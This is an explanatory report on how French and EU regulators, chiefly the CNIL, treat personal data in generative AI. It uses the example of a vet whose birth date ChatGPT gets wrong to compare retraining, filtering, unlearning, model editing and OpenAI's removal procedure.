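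But the Council also wants to make it easier to train AI. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb accused it of creating "massive loopholes for AI", and Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's position would open up personal data for training. So the definition could survive while the conditions for using personal data in training loosen. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and the Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text with the Commission's help.

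### A role for the CNIL under the AI Act

In September 2023, Denis argued that the data protection authority was an obvious candidate to supervise generative AI because the technology is largely a matter of data. She cited a 2022 study by the Conseil d'État, which found that regulating AI and regulating data were closely linked and proposed making the CNIL the national supervisor for AI. In her written answers of January 2024, she noted that the EDPB, the Senate and France's Defender of Rights had supported the idea. She also described how the Dutch data protection authority has a department that coordinates the oversight of algorithms, separately from GDPR work. A month later, the report by Pradal and Rambaud recommended entrusting the oversight of generative AI to an enlarged CNIL.

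One reason to be wary of the idea is that an authority tends to see new problems in terms of the law it knows. Another is that the AI Act also covers product safety in lifts, toys and medical devices, where the CNIL has no particular expertise. Denis acknowledged that other bodies would supervise those products, and that the CNIL might have to reorganise to take on a central role.

The government's September 2025 scheme divided the work among about twenty bodies, coordinated by the DGCCRF, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate. The CNIL still has a large share. In December 2025 Denis told the law committee that the CNIL would police banned practices such as social scoring, and that it should supervise most kinds of high-risk system, including those used in education, employment and border control, sometimes jointly with another authority. She spoke conditionally because Parliament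 still had to approve the designations. She also warned that without more resources the CNIL might not fully meet the expectations attached to its new tasks. Its budget had not grown between 2024 and 2025.

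## Can people see, correct or erase what a model holds about them?

People can see and delete most of what they type into a chatbot, and they have rights over the texts that developers use to train it. Correcting the trained model is much harder, and in September 2023 Denis told deputies that it was technically impossible. The CNIL now thinks developers can do it by retraining the model, but that the cost will often justify filtering the answers instead.

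Denis made the claim while explaining that inspectors must examine a system like ChatGPT at three levels: the chat application, the training database and the model itself. Vallet had used the same levels in his slides that June, so they probably came from the CNIL's technical staff. For example, suppose a vet in Limoges was born on 12 June 1984, but ChatGPT gives her date of birth as 3 March 1979 whenever someone asks.

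### What users type

At the application level, Denis wanted inspectors to check that users know how the company handles what they type, can object to its later use and can obtain a copy. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets users obtain a copy and object to later use, including by opting out of having their conversations used for training. When someone deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. It may also keep text that the user had allowed it to train on and that it has already detached from the account. Someone who finds the opt-out setting after a year of using ChatGPT may therefore be unable to have all their earlier conversations erased.

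Many young people don't know what happens to their conversations with AI tools. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the CNIL and Groupe VYV, a French mutual health insurer. In November 2026 the CNIL and VYV published a booklet drawing on the results. According to Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), 48% of the French respondents discussed intimate and personal subjects with AI tools, but only 32% said they knew what happens to information confided to the tools. That share was 46% in Germany and Ireland and 37% in Sweden, according to the CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026).

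The 48% appears to include anyone who asks for advice about stress, low mood, relationships or conflicts, so some of this use may be fairly light. The 32% is the share of people who think they know, so the true figure could be lower. Even among the French respondents who discuss personal matters with AI, only 44% said they knew. Denis had told deputies in 2023 that people don't exercise rights they have never heard of. Because an opt-out protects only people who know they need it, this is a serious weakness.

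None of this helps the vet, whose problem is the answers other people get from ChatGPT. If she types her real date of birth into the chat, the software includes her message in the text the model continues, so later answers in that conversation will probably be right. But her message doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next person who asks may still get 1979.

### What the training database contains

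Denis asked that people be able in practice to access, correct and delete their data in the training database, even when the data come from the open web. Ideally, the developer would also inform the people concerned. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the English version of guidance it issued in 2025, the CNIL treats requests for access, correction or deletion much like those for any other large dataset.

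The size of the training data is one obstacle. Vallet put the training text at about 570 gigabytes, from sources that included the regional newspaper *Ouest-France*, and OpenAI now describes datasets of trillions of tokens. Another obstacle is that a search for the vet's name may also return other people with the same name. The CNIL does not require developers to keep identifying details just to answer requests. A developer that cannot identify the requester's data may say so, but the requester can then supply more information, such as a username or a web page address.

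Suppose the wrong date comes from a half-marathon results page, where the organiser mistyped it. The vet sends the developer the page's address, and the developer corrects or deletes the entry in its copy. This doesn't change any model the developer has already trained. The original page stays online, so the developer may collect the same mistake the next time it gathers text, unless the vet also gets the organiser to fix it.

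But the vet may not know which page the information came from. The consultation draft of the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) would have required developers who scrape the web to keep the address of every page, so that they could give it to people who ask. The final guidance drops that requirement, and developers have to provide only the information they have about their sources. This saves them work but weakens the right of access where the vet needs it most. Schrems had the same difficulty. Fortune (2024) reported that his complaint alleges OpenAI did not disclose where his false birth date came from.

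And if the model made the date up, the training database contains no mistake to correct.

### Why nobody can look up one birth date in the model

A language model has no separate entry for the vet's date of birth because every training text changes the same shared parameters. The size and direction of each change come from this formula:

new θ = old θ − η × ∂(−log *p*)/∂θ

Here θ is a single parameter, −log *p* is the model's error on the next token, and η sets the size of the step. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in θ would change the error. In GPT-3, the procedure can adjust all 175 billion parameters at each step. Training on the half-marathon page changes a vast number of them slightly, and training on the next page changes the same ones again. The parameters that make "1979" likely after the vet's name also help the model produce other people's birth dates and write grammatical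 French. The CNIL calls each text's contribution "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on methods for tracing it.

In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI argues that its models keep no copies of their training data, much as a teacher can explain an idea without reciting the textbook. It also says there that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data, which suggests that the models can sometimes repeat it.

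A developer can still test a model from the outside, for example by asking for the vet's date of birth 200 times in fresh conversations. If 3 March 1979 comes back 180 times, the model has probably learned it from a text. If the dates are scattered, it is probably guessing. The test can mislead because guesses are not completely random. A first name that was popular in the late 1970s, for instance, will make those years more likely. The CNIL also warns that an answer may come from correlations in other people's data.

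It recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure of this kind, with carefully chosen questions. If the test confirms that the model has memorised something about the vet, the developer should tell her and give her examples of the answers. If the developer cannot rule this out, it should tell her that too. This partly provides the "concrete" right of access to the model that Denis had called for, although the vet receives test results rather than a copy of everything the model has learned about her.

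### Impossible, or too expensive?

Denis said that correcting data in a trained model was technically impossible because it would mean retraining the whole model. But a developer can retrain a model if it still has the training data and is willing to pay for the computing. Correction is therefore expensive rather than impossible, and whether the law can require it depends on how much is at stake for the person.

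OpenAI had already told the Garante that it could not correct data in the model, as Vallet noted in June 2023. Denis was therefore making the same claim as OpenAI, whose service was the subject of complaints to the CNIL, and she gave no independent evidence for it in her remarks. She may only have meant that nobody could correct a finished model quickly on request, which fairly described commercial practice at the time.

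The CNIL has since moved away from the word "impossible". In its 2025 guidance, it describes retraining as the most effective remedy, one that can "erase or rectify data at the heart of the model". The developer changes the training data and then retrains the model, and may handle several requests together. It can extend the usual one-month deadline by up to two months if the requests are complex or numerous. If it cannot retrain in that time, it may filter the model's answers until the next training run.

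Cost comes in when the CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the burden on the company. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model trained on many public sources. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse.
- An insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person did not object to the use of their data before training.

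The vet's case falls somewhere in between. A birth date that is wrong by five years is less serious than the CNIL's examples of harmful inaccuracies, which are answers that accuse someone of a crime or present a living person as dead. A company could probably refuse to retrain a model for her alone, but it would have a weaker case for ignoring her request the next time it trains one, because it would already be paying for the training and correcting one more page would add little to the cost.

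Retraining might not fix the answer, though. One corrected results page among billions of documents may be too little for the model to learn the right date. If the developer deletes the page instead, the new model has even less information about the date and may generate a wrong one. The vet could then get a different wrong date in each conversation instead of the same one every time. So Denis was too pessimistic about developers' ability to change what a model has learned, but even the full retraining she ruled out does not guarantee a correct answer.

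In her prepared remarks, Denis named deletion as a right over the training database but not over the model. For the model, she mentioned only access and objection before turning to correction. If the need to retrain makes correction impossible, it ought to make deletion impossible too. But a successful objection under the GDPR normally leads to erasure, and the CNIL's guidance closely links the two rights. By including objection, she may have meant that the data must be removed from the model, or only that the chatbot must stop displaying them.

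### Filters, editing and unlearning

Denis suggested using "modules" to correct a model's errors or inaccuracies instead of changing the model itself, but she didn't describe them. Vallet had been more specific in June, when he asked whether filters could extend the right to be forgotten to language models. A search engine can remove a page from the results for someone's name while the page stays online. Similarly, a filter could stop a chatbot from giving information about a person without altering the model. He thought the comparison was limited because people use language models for much more than finding web pages.

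The CNIL's July 2024 draft presented retraining as the way to correct or erase data in a model and did not mention filters as an alternative. The final version allows filters where retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer shows that they are effective and hard to get around.

A filter is software that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules to those based on a list of people who have complained. Under a general rule, the software would recognise names and dates in an answer and mask the birth date of any private individual. The vet would not have to ask, but the filter would hide correct dates as well as false ones. A list can expose the people on it. If ChatGPT gives birth dates for every vet in Limoges except one, a user can guess that she objected.

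Either kind of filter can miss the same fact stated in another form. A filter that looks for dates may let through an answer that the vet was 21 in the summer of 2000, and anyone can work out the false birth year from that.

Researchers are also looking for ways to change a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In machine unlearning, they try to bring the model to the state it would have reached if it had never seen a particular text. The CNIL mentions influence functions, which estimate how much a text contributed to the parameters. The exact calculation uses a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 3 × 10²² entries for GPT-3, so researchers have to use approximations. The CNIL calls the advances in this field promising, but does not think a developer can yet, in general, find everything a model has memorised about one person.

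Model editing instead changes a limited set of parameters until the model gives an answer that researchers have chosen. The method already existed when Denis spoke, which is another reason to doubt the word "impossible". But an edit can fail when someone rephrases the question, and it can also change the model's answers about other people. A company that had to make thousands of edits would need to check for both problems after each batch.

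For the vet, the remedies would work out roughly as follows:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the corrected page | The new model no longer learns 1979 from that page | Old copies of the model, and the chance that the new one guesses |
| Unlearning the page | The page has less influence on the current model | No right date to replace the wrong one |
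| Editing the model | Her real date becomes the most likely answer | Possible errors when users word the question differently; the next model may need a new edit |
| Filtering the answer | ChatGPT stops showing the date | The parameters, and any other service that runs the model without the filter |
| A module that supplies the right date | ChatGPT gives 12 June 1984 | The parameters, plus a new record of her real date of birth |

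A module that supplies the correct date of birth would come closest to correction in the ordinary sense. It would suit a deputy like Bothorel, whose date of birth is public. A private person might well prefer that the model give no date, since the company would have to store her real one to supply it.

### What OpenAI offers Europeans

OpenAI now has a procedure for people in the vet's position, which goes further than its reply to Schrems. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to stop inaccurate, excessive or outdated information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

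The vet must fill in a form on OpenAI's privacy portal, link to conversations in which the date appears, explain why it is wrong and prove who she is, for example with a government-issued identity document. That document would confirm her age, but it would also give the company her exact date of birth, which its chatbot had failed to produce.

The company then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as her role in public life, the sensitivity of the information and the effect on her. It warns that it may refuse her request and that it cannot investigate disputed facts itself. A wrong birth date should be an easy case, but a disputed account of why someone left a job would be much harder because the person may have no document that proves the chatbot wrong.

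The procedure is designed for removal. OpenAI also accepts requests for correction under its privacy policy, but it promises only to consider them based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The vet can therefore reasonably hope that the false date will disappear, but she has no assurance that the right one will replace it.

She should also check whether ChatGPT searched the web before it answered. If it did, it may have copied the date from the half-marathon page, and the quickest solution is to ask the organiser to correct it. The CNIL says in its guidance that people can blame a model for an error that comes from a search or a connected database, and then send their request to the wrong organisation.

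It is hard to tell how well OpenAI's procedure works, because the company does not publish a separate figure for people who asked it to change what ChatGPT says about them. In its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and says that it completed 98.6% of them in whole or in part, with an average response time of less than 72 hours. Most of these requests were probably about account details, such as a misspelt name or an old email address. The only reason OpenAI gives for refusals is that it could not verify the account, which has little to do with weighing privacy against freedom of expression.
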